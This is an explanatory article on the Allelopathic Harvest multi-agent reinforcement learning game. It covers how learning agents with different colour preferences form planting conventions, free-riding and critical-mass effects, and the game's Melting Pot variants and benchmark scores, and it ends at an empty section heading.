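# Allelopathic Harvest: how learning agents with different tastes settle on one crop

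## The game and its incentives

Allelopathic Harvest is a computer game that AI researchers use to study a common problem in groups: everyone gains if the group settles on one option, but members disagree about which one. Two merging firms with different computer systems have this problem if both would gain from a single system but each wants to keep its own. In the game, the options are berry colours. Twenty-four players share a field of berry plants. Plants of any colour ripen faster the more of them there are, and players differ in which colour they find most rewarding to eat. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) introduced the game at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. Their players were artificial agents that began without knowing the rules and had to learn by trial and error what the field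 could yield.

Such a group needs a convention, a shared pattern of behaviour that each member follows because the others do, where another pattern could have served. Driving on the right in the United States is a stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Eating and sleeping are regular habits too, but nobody eats or sleeps only because other people do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without explicit agreement. Drivers and rowers mostly don't care which pattern they follow, as long as there is a shared one, but the berry players do, which makes their problem harder.

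### Two concerts and a public good

Game theory has a two-person version of the conflict, called Bach or Stravinsky (or, in older books, the Battle of the Sexes). In Osborne's (2004) textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, two people want to go out together and can choose a Bach concert or a Stravinsky concert. The first person prefers Bach, the second prefers Stravinsky, and neither enjoys either concert alone. Each cell of the table gives the first person's payoff, followed by the second person's.

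| | Second person goes to Bach | Second person goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First person goes to Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First person goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Both people attending the Bach concert is a Nash equilibrium. The Stravinsky lover gets only 1 there, but would get 0 by going to hear Stravinsky alone. Both attending Stravinsky is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both outcomes are also Pareto optimal, which means that no other outcome would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theory thus narrows four outcomes to two, but Osborne acknowledges in a plain-language article for a music festival, Philharmonie Luxembourg's *Bach or Stravinsky* (2006), that the payoffs do not determine which concert the pair will attend.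 According to the textbook chapter, Nash's theory describes the outcomes at which experienced players of a game settle, but does not explain how they reach them or whether 10 plays or 1,000 would be enough.

The concertgoers only have to agree, but in the berry field somebody also has to do the planting, so the theory of public goods applies. A pure public good, such as national defence, is one that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains why people are tempted not to contribute to such goods. If the others produce the good, a member of the group will enjoy it without contributing, and if they don't, one contribution will not bring it about, so the member does better by holding back either way. If enough members reason like this, the good is never produced, or a few contributors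 produce too little of it while the rest enjoy the result. Hume saw that the problem is worse in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that the project fails without them, but a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

A field of one colour, a monoculture, works much like a public good. No player owns the ripening rate, so faster ripening benefits whoever is eating, while the players who did the planting gave up time to produce it. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the public good is impure, because a berry that one player eats is gone for the others.

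### Learning without a model

The players in the 2020 experiments were reinforcement learners, agents that try actions, collect rewards, and gradually shift towards the actions that have earned rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, each pursuing its own reward while adapting to what the others do. Researchers usually model this as a Markov game. At every step the environment is in some state, each player sees part of it and picks an action, and the actions together determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r is its own reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

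Köster and colleagues gave each agent its own neural network, trained only on that agent's experience. The agents had no channel for messages and no common planner, a setup called independent learning. According to *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026), this approach is attractive because it scales without the communication and synchronisation that central coordination needs, but it is difficult to get such learners to converge reasonably efficiently.

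The agents were also model-free, which gave the 2020 paper its title. A model-free learner stores values for its actions and adjusts them using the rewards it has already received. A model-based learner knows, or works out, how the world responds to its actions and uses this knowledge to plan. If a food that used to be good turns bad, a model-based learner changes its behaviour at once, whereas a model-free learner changes only after several poor rewards. Psychologists and neuroscientists associate model-free learning with habit.

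Conventions can plausibly come from reasoning or from habit. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine meeting someone in New York without having arranged a place, and most of them chose Grand Central Station. They had one attempt and no practice, so they must have reasoned about what others would think of. A jazz band with a new member, by contrast, rehearses until the playing fits together, and has to rehearse again when the circumstances of the performance change. Classical game theory has mostly explained conventions through reasoning and mutual knowledge. Köster and colleagues wanted to know whether habit alone could produce a convention in a world too large for anyone to survey, among players who want different things.

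### The field and its rules

An episode starts with 685 unripe berry plants on a grid of 50 by 30 squares, 137 plants in each of five colours. At every step each unripe plant has some chance of ripening. A player that walks over a ripe berry eats it and receives a reward of 2 if the berry has the player's favourite colour and 1 if it has any other. The plant turns unripe again and keeps its colour. The episode ends after 8,000 steps, and the next one starts from the same even mixture, so any change the players made to the mix of colours is lost.

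Köster and colleagues call an agent's ranking of colours by reward its taste. The default setting has four tastes with six players each, and no player favours the fifth colour.

Besides eating, players can plant. Each has five planting beams, one per colour, and a beam changes an unripe plant to the beam's colour. Beams don't affect ripe berries, and planting earns no reward. A player takes on the colour it plants and keeps it until it plants a different one, so others nearby can see which colour it last planted but not which colour it likes.

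Players can also zap each other. The beam removes whoever it hits from the game for 200 steps, and the shooter has to wait 200 steps before firing again. A hit earns no reward in itself, but it keeps a rival from competing for nearby berries and from planting during that time.

Each player sees only a window of 11 by 11 squares, reaching nine squares ahead, one behind and five to either side. That is 121 of the grid's 1,500 squares, or about 8 percent. How fast any plant ripens depends on the colours of the entire field, which no player ever sees.

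### Why one colour ripens faster

The chance that an unripe plant ripens depends on how many plants in the whole field share its colour. Köster and colleagues call this function F and describe it as rising ever more steeply, so each additional plant of a colour speeds up ripening by more than the one before. The cube function, F(x) = x³, illustrates this shape, though it is not the curve used in the game. Here x is a colour's share of the field, and the full ripening rate is 1. In the even starting mixture, each colour has a fifth of the field, and its plants ripen at 0.008 of the full rate. A colour with half the field ripens at 0.125 of the full rate. If all plants are one colour, they ripen at the full rate, which is 125 times the starting rate.

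The exact curve is uncertain, because the formula in the paper's appendix cannot be right. It gives the ripening probability as p = 0.0000025b + 0.000009b³, where b is the number of berries of the same colour. A probability cannot exceed 1, but the formula passes 1 at 49 berries and reaches about 23 at 137, the number at the start of every episode. If it held, every plant would ripen immediately from the first step and nobody would have a reason to plant anything. The formula also fails if b is read as a share of the field. The highest possible probability would then be 0.0000115, and only about 63 berries would ripen in a whole episode, fewer than three per player, even if the whole field were one colour. The curve that Köster and colleagues plot is a better guide, and it bends upwards as a colour becomes more common. A later version of the game, in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), uses a straight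 line instead, p = 0.000005b.

The long episodes are meant to make planting worthwhile. If everyone joins in, the players can recolour the field fairly quickly and then eat at a much faster rate for the thousands of steps that remain. But Köster and colleagues trained the agents with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. An agent that stops eating to plant therefore gives up berries now for a later gain that it discounts heavily and shares with the other 23 players.

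Köster and colleagues note that for a population with two tastes and two colours, the game is strategically equivalent to Bach or Stravinsky. The rewards for berries also match that game's payoffs of 2 and 1. But while the concertgoers each make one decision, the berry players have no single action for choosing red and have to settle on a colour through thousands of small movements and beams.

The word "Allelopathic" in the game's name refers to allelopathy, the influence that plants have on each other through the chemicals they release. A walnut tree, for example, stunts the growth of plants around it. The botanist Hans Molisch coined the term in 1937 after noticing that apples and pears ripened early when stored next to fruit of early-ripening varieties, so the term covers helpful effects as well as harmful ones.

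Allelopathic Harvest draws on an earlier game, Allelopathy. It was one of the games Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) used in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* to test a training method in which a subpopulation of agents grows when its members earn more. Shrubs of different types grew on an open field, and a seed was less likely to grow when more shrubs of other types stood near it. The agents ate the shrubs. Their reward rose as they kept eating one type, up to 250, and fell back to 1 when they switched. An agent that specialised in one type therefore removed shrubs that suppressed the other type, which helped the agents that ate that other type. Populations of four separately learning species earned more in this game than populations of a single species.

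Köster and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, credit it as the inspiration for their ripening rule. Agents with different diets are useful to each other in Allelopathy, but they hinder each other in Allelopathic Harvest because the number of plants is constant and every plant that turns red means one fewer blue plant.

### Why a monoculture would last

Suppose the whole field is red. Eating does not change a plant's colour, so the field stays red without upkeep, and players can spend all their time harvesting. Köster and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, even a player who prefers another colour has no reason to replant, so a monoculture is a Nash equilibrium.

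Take a player that prefers blue and finds a blue berry t times as rewarding as a red one. Suppose that by planting blue it can shift a share δ of the field. The ripening rate of the red plants then drops from F(1) to F(1 − δ), and blue plants, of which there were none, now ripen at the rate F(δ). The player loses F(1) − F(1 − δ) and gains t × F(δ). Planting blue does not pay as long as

t < (F(1) − F(1 − δ)) / F(δ).

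With the cube function and a player that can shift 5 percent of the field, the loss is 1 − 0.95³, or 0.142625, and F(δ) is 0.05³, or 0.000125. The ratio is 1,141, so a blue berry would have to be more than 1,141 times as rewarding as a red one for the planting to be worthwhile. In most of the experiments it was twice as rewarding. The threshold would be even higher if the calculation included the time the player spends planting instead of eating.

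The margin is wide enough to tolerate some error in the assumptions. The inequality treats the player's return as if it followed the ripening rates directly, although 24 players share the harvest. If the blue lover ate every blue berry itself and bore only a twenty-fourth of the loss in red ones, the limit would fall from 1,141 to about 48, still far above 2. The limit also falls as δ grows. It is 7 when δ is half the field and drops below 2 only when the deviator can turn about 79 percent of the field blue, which no single player could plausibly do. Most of the margin comes from the curvature of F. If F were a straight line, the loss and the gain in ripening rate would be equal and the limit would be exactly 1, too low to cover a taste ratio of 2. Counting berries, which also accounts for the number of plants of each colour, would raise this straight-line limit to 39.

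The proof assumes that F rises ever more steeply, that play begins in a monoculture, and that only one player deviates while the others carry on as before. It also assumes that this player can change only a small part of the field. The theorem therefore does not rule out two-thirds of the players switching to blue together.

A red monoculture is Pareto optimal because it leaves the players that prefer red as well off as they can be. Every plant bears their favourite berry and ripens at the highest rate, so any change to the field would make them worse off, even if it helped others. The argument requires at least two tastes in the population. A red field would not be Pareto optimal if all 24 players preferred blue, because everyone would gain from replacing it with a blue one.

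Köster and colleagues state that every monoculture is Pareto optimal, which is slightly too strong for their own default setting. No player there favours the fifth colour, so changing a field of that colour to red would double the reward per berry for players who favour red and leave everyone else's at 1. A monoculture of the fifth colour is therefore not Pareto optimal, though it is still a Nash equilibrium, because no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

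The proof also relies on the claim that any increase in the monoculture fraction, the share of plants that have the most common colour, is a Pareto improvement. This is not always true. In a field that is half red and half blue, with the cube function and a taste ratio of 2, a blue lover's return by the theorem's measure is 0.125 from red plus twice 0.125 from blue, or 0.375. When red reaches 60 percent, that return falls to 0.344. It recovers only after red passes two-thirds of the field, then rises to 1 in the full monoculture. The theorem still holds, because the red lovers' position is enough to establish it. But players who would be far better off in a red field than in a mixed one can see their returns fall during the transition, which the equilibrium proof does not cover because it begins with the field already in one colour. The agents in the experiments usually began with five colours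 in equal shares, and they stalled well short of a monoculture.

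## How the agents form conventions, and where they stall

Each of the 24 agents started with a neural network with random weights, so it had to learn from experience even which berries it liked. The network received the pixels of the small part of the field the agent could see, and it had a memory that carried information from one step to the next. From these it produced a probability for each of the agent's 12 possible actions and an estimate of future reward. When an action turned out better than the estimate, training made it more likely in similar situations. Köster and colleagues ran 100 copies of the game in parallel to collect enough experience. A standard run lasted 10 million steps, or 1,250 episodes, and each network controlled the same player throughout.

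### Measuring a convention

If the field turns mostly red in a population that mostly likes red, the agents may simply have followed their own tastes, with no convention at all. Köster and colleagues therefore measure a convention by how far the field departs from the mix of colours that pure taste-seeking would produce. They write the degree of conventionality as

C = M(Σ_TS, Σ).

Here Σ is the average share of each colour during play, and Σ_TS is the expected share if every agent worked only for its favourite colour, no matter how much eating time it lost. M is any metric for the distance between two distributions.

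To find Σ_TS, they assume that all agents are equally able to change the field, so each colour's expected share equals the share of agents that prefer it. In one of their experiments, 11 agents preferred red, groups of 5, 4 and 4 preferred three other colours, and nobody preferred the fifth. The expected shares are then 0.46, 0.21, 0.17, 0.17 and 0. Suppose the whole field turns red. A common metric, total variation distance, adds up the differences between actual and expected shares and halves the sum:

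½ × (13/24 + 5/24 + 4/24 + 4/24 + 0) = 13/24, or about 0.54.

54 percent of the plants differ in colour from what taste alone would predict. If all 24 agents preferred red, the distance would be 0, because taste alone would produce a red field. The definition therefore applies only to populations whose members want different outcomes.

The measure can mislead because it captures distance from the baseline but not direction. An untouched field, with a fifth of the plants in each colour, is 0.27 away. A field that is 58 percent red, with the rest evenly divided, is only 0.23 away, although its agents have clearly coordinated more. Interpreting the measure therefore requires the colour shares, which are mostly what Köster and colleagues report.

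Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, also measure conventions as a distance from a convention-free baseline. They study Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. They calculate from the rules how often a played card should fail if hints carried only their literal meaning, then subtract the actual failure rate. The gap is 1.57 percentage points for agents trained to read hints literally, 21.68 for the agents that rely most on conventions, and 26.16 for human players. This baseline follows exactly from the rules of Hanabi, whereas the one for the berry field depends on assuming that all agents have equal influence. Fukushima and Puphal caution that a positive gap does not prove a convention, since a partner who happens to hint at playable cards also produces a gap.

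### Four starting points

To separate the difficulties the agents face, Köster and colleagues varied whether the field started in one colour or five and whether the agents had one taste or four.

| Starting field | Tastes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All 24 agents prefer yellow | Highest harvest |
| All yellow | Four groups of six, each with its own favourite | Highest harvest, but worth more to the yellow group |
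| Five colours in equal shares | All 24 agents prefer yellow | Lower harvest |
| Five colours in equal shares | Four groups of six, each with its own favourite | Lowest harvest |

Differences in taste did no harm in a field that was already yellow. Agents that preferred other colours soon learned to leave it alone, and the population stopped planting and zapping. This fits the proof that no agent gains by deviating from a monoculture on its own. The agents also left the field yellow when all 24 of them preferred red. They would all have been better off if they had switched together, but they had no way to arrange it.

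The yellow lovers who started with a mixed field all wanted the same crop, yet their average monoculture fraction stalled at about 0.58. Under the cube function used earlier as an illustration, berries whose colour fills 58 percent of the field ripen about 24 times as fast as at the start of an episode, but at only a fifth of the full rate. Köster and colleagues attribute the stall to the free-rider problem: past 0.58, the berries already ripen fast enough that an agent loses more by planting than it gains.

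The agents could also have stalled in much the same way because they were impatient. They gave almost no weight to rewards more than 500 steps away, so they might have stopped planting even if each had received the full benefit of its own work. Giving every agent the group's total reward, or training more patient agents, would help to tell the two explanations apart, but the experiments included neither. The 0.58 figure is an average over episodes that begin at 0.2, so the field must be more uniform than that for part of each episode.

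Free riding can even stop a group from taking up farming. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), learning agents could tend a domesticated plant or forage for a wild one. Cultivation emerged only in groups of up to about five, and only where the wild plant grew slowly enough. In larger groups, agents that ate the crop without tending it kept cultivation from getting started. The 24 berry agents got further, perhaps because a replanted berry keeps its colour for the rest of the episode, while a crop that needs watering takes repeated work.

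When the field was mixed and the agents had four different tastes, they also faced the start-up problem, where early planting is likely to be wasted if too few others support the same colour. The four groups planted a lot, though less than the united population, and made little progress towards any one colour. They also zapped each other more and ate less.

### Critical mass

Köster and colleagues then varied the size of the yellow group, dividing the remaining agents equally among red, green and blue. The runs fell into two clusters. In seven runs, yellow spread widely and the agents ate many berries. In the others, no colour got far ahead and the harvest stayed low. All seven successful runs had a large yellow group, but some failed runs did too, so a large group appears necessary but not sufficient.

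Theories of critical mass usually assume a production curve on which early contributions achieve little until enough people have joined in. Köster and colleagues instead attribute their threshold to disagreement. An agent in a large group is less likely to have its work planted over, so its planting is rewarded more often. The berry field also has a steep production curve, which makes the two explanations hard to separate, but a further test supports theirs. When every agent got the same reward from all five colours, the population became much better at concentrating on one, although the production curve had not changed.

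Seven successes are too few to show where the threshold lies, and it may depend on the agents as much as on the game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested something similar with language models that had to agree on a name. After the agents had settled on one, the experimenters introduced a committed minority that always used another. Although every model played the same game, two switched when the minority reached 20 percent of the population, five needed 30 percent or more, and two never switched at any size tested.

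### The long run towards red

The population with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 trained for longer than usual. The 11 agents that preferred red were the largest group but not a majority. At first, every group planted the colour it preferred. Red became more common, while green and yellow remained as secondary colours. Then the blue group began to plant red. The yellow group later did too, and support for yellow collapsed.

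These agents were helping to establish a colour that gave them half as much reward per berry as their favourite. Köster and colleagues take this as the clearest sign of a convention, because taste alone would not predict it. It is still compatible with self-interest. A colour's ripening rate rises with the cube of its share of the field, so a colour with share x yields berries in proportion to x⁴. Suppose red has 40 percent of the field and blue has 20. Turning another 1 percent of the field red raises the red yield by about 0.0027. Turning it blue raises the blue yield by about 0.00034, which is worth 0.0007 to an agent that gets double reward from blue. If the agent eats the same fraction of every colour's harvest, planting red is worth nearly four times as much to it as planting blue.

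The calculation explains why a blue lover might plant red if it plants at all, but not why it plants instead of leaving the work to others. Total planting fell throughout the run, which Köster and colleagues interpret as agents learning not to overwrite each other's work. More free riding would also reduce planting, and how much each cause contributed can't be determined from the total.

Köster and colleagues conclude from these runs that the game has at least 11 stable states. In one, the colours stay roughly even and the groups remain in conflict. Each of the five colours can also dominate with a share of about 0.58, or fill the whole field, although the agents rarely reached a full monoculture unless they started in one. The researchers call all 11 states conventions, but the word fits the state of conflict only loosely, because agents there mostly follow their own tastes and undo each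 other's planting.

### Strong tastes, bright colours and disabled beams

The larger group's preference does not always prevail. In one test, 16 agents preferred red and received the usual reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other 8 preferred green, and Köster and colleagues raised these agents' reward for green berries from run to run. When that reward was very high, the minority shifted the field towards green, because even a slow-ripening green berry was worth the time they spent planting.

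Köster and colleagues also tested whether a group benefits from having a few enthusiasts. They expected a mixed group to do better, because people with an unusually strong interest in a goal might act first and draw the others in. They set up three groups of eight. In two groups, every member received 3 for its favourite berry, while in the third the reward ranged from 2 to 5 and averaged 3. Over six runs, the uniform groups generally spread their colours further. Having enough agents that all found planting worthwhile may have mattered more than having enthusiasts, but six runs are too few to be sure.

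Appearance also influenced which colour the agents settled on. With four equal groups, no colour had an advantage in numbers, so Köster and colleagues made one colour at a time more than twice as bright as the others, and the brighter colour spread. The networks add up the brightness of what they see, so brighter berries affect them more. Most of Schelling's participants converged on Grand Central Station in a similar way, but the agents did not reason about what others would notice. Their shared bias towards brightness broke the tie. Language models can break ties in a similar way. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, agents running on five of the models picked the same name in each of their first 20 interactions, although random choices would match only one time in ten. When each agent saw the names in a different order, agreement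 took longer, but they settled on the same name as before.

Researchers disagree about whether the power to punish helps groups cooperate. Here, the agents agreed more when Köster and colleagues disabled the zapping beam. They measured agreement by the entropy of the colours, which is highest when all colours are equally common and zero in a monoculture. Entropy was lower without zapping. When walls divided the field into four connected quadrants, agents had less room to escape and zapped each other more. An agent could gain from zapping any competitor near a ripe berry, whatever that competitor had planted, so the beam did little to discourage free riding in particular. The benefit of disabling it therefore does not show that punishment in general is harmful. Later researchers built agents that punish according to a shared norm.

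### Habit or planning

The agents formed partial conventions without reasoning about what others would do, and some abandoned their own favourite colour. The experiments show that habit-like learning can produce a convention, but not that it does so easily. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) write in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* that learners that share no information usually cannot settle on a beneficial equilibrium unless the environment is especially favourable, and they cite the 2020 experiments in support. A dominant group or an unusually bright colour would make an environment favourable in this sense.

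One experiment tested directly for the flexibility that planning would provide. Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks instead of 24. Five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. For each episode, they filled the 24 places by drawing at random from the 12, and could draw the same network more than once. Agents that preferred red took 10 places on average, but the balance changed with every draw, so a flexible population could have chosen a different colour each time. The agents did not learn to do this. Their failure is consistent with habit, but the task would be hard for a planner too, because each agent sees only a small part of the field and would have to guess the balance of tastes from the planting nearby.

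A rival account holds that people create conventions by planning and then maintain them by habit. Köster and colleagues trace this idea to Epstein's *Learning to Be Thoughtless* (2001), which simulated agents that learn how much to think as well as which norm to follow. Once a norm is entrenched, the agents conform without thinking. If the rival account is right, the fact that people follow a convention by habit doesn't show how it began. Köster and colleagues accept that some conventions may have this history, perhaps including which side of the road people drive on. They claim only that model-free learning can produce a convention by itself. They add that behaviour can become automatic and still depend on planning.

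For this last point they cite *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2015). Volunteers made a choice that usually led to one pair of options but sometimes to another, then chose again for a possible reward. A model-free learner repeats a first choice that ended in reward, while a planner also considers whether the reward came by the usual route. Among beginners, a distracting number task reduced the estimated weight of planning by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another group, which had practiced for two days, showed no significant reduction. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* likewise reports that training on this kind of task did not shift people much from planning to model-free choice.

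Both findings weaken the assumption that practice turns planning into habit. They also weaken an argument for the habit account, because a jazz band that plays fluently after many rehearsals may still be planning. The task is not an ideal test of either view because its rewards keep changing, and researchers think unstable conditions hinder habit formation (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*).

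Nebe and colleagues also question whether model-free learning is a good model of habit. They varied how often people performed an action separately from how much it was rewarded, and found that repetition strengthened habits, while habit strength had little to do with measures based on reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a possible mechanism in mice. One dopamine signal depended on how unexpected an action was, regardless of reward, and made the mice more likely to repeat it. In a computer model, this signal alone was not enough for learning rewarded behaviour, but it stabilised behaviour already learned through reward. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, review both ideas of habit and expect that more than one process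 is involved.

The berry agents had no such mechanism for repetition, so the experiments are more direct evidence about learning from reward than about human habit. Adding one might make an established red field more secure, or it might keep each group planting its own colour, as it did early on.

The evidence also comes from few runs and one design of learner. The long shift towards red comes from a single run, although Köster and colleagues obtained similar results from other random starting weights. Vinitsky and colleagues ran an adapted version of the game 20 times and found wide variation between runs, but they used nearly the same network. Neither set of experiments shows whether agents with a different architecture, or agents that give more weight to future rewards, would also stall near 0.58 or need an equally large leading group.

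Köster and colleagues suggest that planning might help a population get past the free-rider problem, but results from more recent agents give some reason for doubt. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) describes agents that keep written notes while they share a river and an orchard. Cleaning the river disadvantages the agent that does it but makes apples grow for all. The agents cleaned actively at first, but over time fewer and fewer of them did the work. One wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Each agent saw only its own reward in apples, so it could credit a good harvest to its own picking and overlook the cleaning that had made it possible.

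## The Melting Pot version and its tests

Most of the 2020 experiments observed agents alongside the ones they had trained with. Such agents can learn habits that work in their own group but fail with others. Melting Pot, a suite of 21 games that DeepMind released in 2021, checks for this by placing trained agents among unfamiliar ones. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes Allelopathic Harvest in the suite but changes its rules enough to alter the incentives.

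### Training at home, testing among strangers

Melting Pot separates a game world, called the substrate, from the players in it. The substrate includes the map and the rules. Researchers can train their agents, called the focal population, on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. In a test, a background population fills some of the places in the game. The organisers trained these background agents separately, and the focal agents have never met them. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario. During the test, the focal agents can still remember what they have seen in the current episode, but their networks no longer change.

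The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the total reward the focal players earn in an episode divided by the number of focal players.

In resident mode, focal players outnumber the strangers, and the test is whether their cooperation survives the strangers' presence. In visitor mode, focal players are the minority and have to cope with the majority's conventions. Leibo and colleagues also ran a universalisation test, which fills every place with copies of one agent. An agent that leaves the planting to others does badly in this test because its copies do the same. Focal players are drawn at random, so a designer can't train one agent to plant and another to eat and count on both being selected.

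### The changed rules

| | 2020 experiments | Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 24 | 16 |
| Plants | 685 in five colours | 348 in three colours |
| Chance of ripening | Rises ever more steeply with the colour's share | 0.000005 per step for each plant of the same colour |
| Episode | 8,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Effect of a zap | Removal for 200 steps | A freeze of 25 steps; a second hit within 50 steps brings removal for 25 steps and a penalty of 10 |
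| Wait between shots | 200 steps | 4 steps |

The new beam is a better tool for punishment. The first hit leaves a visible mark that fades after 50 steps, and a second hit before then brings a penalty that cancels the reward from ten ordinary berries. One player can deliver both hits, since it waits only four steps between shots. Players can also see more easily who deserves punishment. They still take on the colour they last planted, but now they sometimes turn white when they eat, so a white player has probably eaten more recently than it has planted.

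Leibo and colleagues describe the players' tastes inconsistently. They write that players prefer different colours, but the detailed rules in their appendix give every player a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other. The detailed rules may well be accurate, since the first release fully supported only games in which all players have the same role. If everyone prefers red, players no longer disagree about which colour to plant, and the only remaining problem is getting the planting done. *Melting Pot 2.0* added roles to the suite and restored the disagreement, with eight players preferring red, eight preferring green and none preferring blue.

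### What agreement is worth

The straight-line ripening rule makes it easy to work out the most that players could earn. Suppose they eat every berry the moment it ripens. A colour with b plants then yields 2,000 × 0.000005 × b × b, or 0.01b², berries per episode. Real harvests are smaller, because a ripe berry that nobody has eaten blocks the next one. With version 2.0's tastes, and with players sharing the berries equally unless the table says otherwise, the upper bounds are:

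| Field | Berries per player | Reward if the player prefers red | Reward if the player prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours in equal shares | 25 | 34 | 34 |
| All red | 76 | 151 | 76 |
| Half red, half green, each group eating only its own colour | 38 | 76 | 76 |

Everyone gains by leaving the even mixture for a monoculture of either colour. But a green lover earns the same in a red monoculture as in the half-and-half split, so once the groups have divided the field, a group gains nothing by giving in to the other. The steeper curve of 2020 made giving in more attractive. With the cube function used earlier as an illustration, green lovers would earn four times as much in a red monoculture as in the split.

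Green lovers also lose reward during the shift from a half-and-half field to a mostly red one. If all players share both colours equally, a green lover can earn up to 57 in a half-and-half field. This maximum falls to 50 when red reaches two-thirds and returns to 57 only when red reaches five-sixths. A group that learns from recent rewards has little reason to keep going through that dip.

### Whether a monoculture still holds

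The 2020 proof that no single player gains by leaving a monoculture fails under the straight-line rule, where its limit on the taste ratio t is only 1. The monoculture may be stable all the same once the number of plants counts too. A colour with a share x of the field has a harvest proportional to x². Turning a share δ from red to green therefore costs 2δ − δ² in red berries and brings in δ² in green ones. If the deviator gets an equal share of both harvests, replanting doesn't pay as long as

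t < (2δ − δ²) / δ² = 2/δ − 1.

For a player that can replant 5 percent of the field, this gives the limit of 39 mentioned earlier, far above the actual ratio of 2.

The margin shrinks if the deviator can keep its green berries to itself, because it then receives the whole green harvest and bears only a sixteenth of the loss in red. At 5 percent of the field the limit drops to 39/16, or about 2.4, and a private patch of 22 plants or more would leave the deviator better off. With 50 plants, a green lover's upper bound would rise from 76 to about 105, minus whatever it lost by stopping to plant and guard them. Under the cube function, a patch with the same share of the field would still have left it worse off. Such a patch may be hard to hold, because nothing keeps other agents out and a passing red lover would eat green berries or turn the plants red again. Still, unlike the original monoculture,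 the Melting Pot one depends on that difficulty.

### The first scores

Leibo and colleagues used each of three learning methods to train 16 agents together: A3C, the type of learner used in 2020; V-MPO, a newer general method; and OPRE, a method designed for games with several players. Each method had a selfish version, in which agents received their own rewards, and a reward-sharing version, in which they received the group's average. The scores below are average rewards per focal player.

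| Test | A3C selfish / sharing | OPRE selfish / sharing | V-MPO selfish / sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agents they trained with | 63.8 / 60.4 | 61.4 / 92.4 | 33.1 / 48.5 |
| Hosting one stranger that plants green | 42.6 / 37.9 | 36.4 / 50.6 | 60.7 / 36.2 |
| Four visitors among twelve green planters | 137.5 / 14.0 | 140.3 / 39.1 | 125.5 / 32.8 |
| Sixteen copies of one agent | 51.1 / 41.1 | 43.2 / 74.9 | 32.9 / 42.7 |

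Agents that acted at random scored −17.8 in the training setting, presumably because they kept zapping each other into penalties.

The 2020 experiments left open whether agents stop planting because others share the benefit or because they are impatient. The top row bears on this question. Reward-sharing removes the temptation to free ride, and it raised the training score by about half for OPRE and V-MPO but made little difference for A3C. Even a score of 92.4 is far below 151, the upper bound for a red field if everyone prefers red, so free riding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The agents discounted the future as steeply as those of 2020, and a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

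Among the green planters, the selfish agents did far better than the reward-sharing ones. Leibo and colleagues designed this scenario to see whether visitors who prefer red would give up their own colour and join their hosts' convention. But a green berry is worth only 1 to these visitors, so an equal share of a green monoculture would bring them at most 76 each. The four A3C agents averaged 137.5, which in such a field would mean eating about 45 percent of everything it could produce, although they make up a quarter of the players. They probably ate while their hosts planted. A visitor that never plants anything leaves the green field intact and still scores well, so a high score isn't evidence that the visitor adopted the convention.

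A low score is ambiguous too. An agent trained on the group's average reward has no incentive to be the one who eats a berry, so it may leave it to its hosts. Leibo and colleagues found that, across the suite, hosts earned more on average with reward-sharing visitors than with selfish ones, even though the reward-sharing visitors did worse on the main score.

*Melting Pot 2.0* repeated the comparison with retuned learners and three training runs for each method. Selfish agents again scored higher on average across the suite, but reward-sharing agents did better in several games, including Clean Up, where players must leave an orchard to clean the river that feeds it.

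### The scenarios in version 2.0

Version 2.0 tests the berry players in three situations. In two of them, four focal players who prefer red visit twelve agents, which plant green in one situation and red in the other. The organisers picked these hosts from a larger set of trained agents because they tended to plant that colour. With equal shares, the focal players can score at most 76 in an all-green field and 151 in an all-red one. An agent could therefore behave the same way in both fields and score twice as much in the red one.

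The remaining scenario has fourteen residents (the focal players), most of whom prefer red, and two outsiders that plant red or green. If the outsiders plant against the residents' convention, the residents are supposed to zap them. But two outsiders can do only limited damage, and zapping takes time away from eating. Residents that ignore the outsiders might score as well as those that enforce the convention.

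### The 2023 contest

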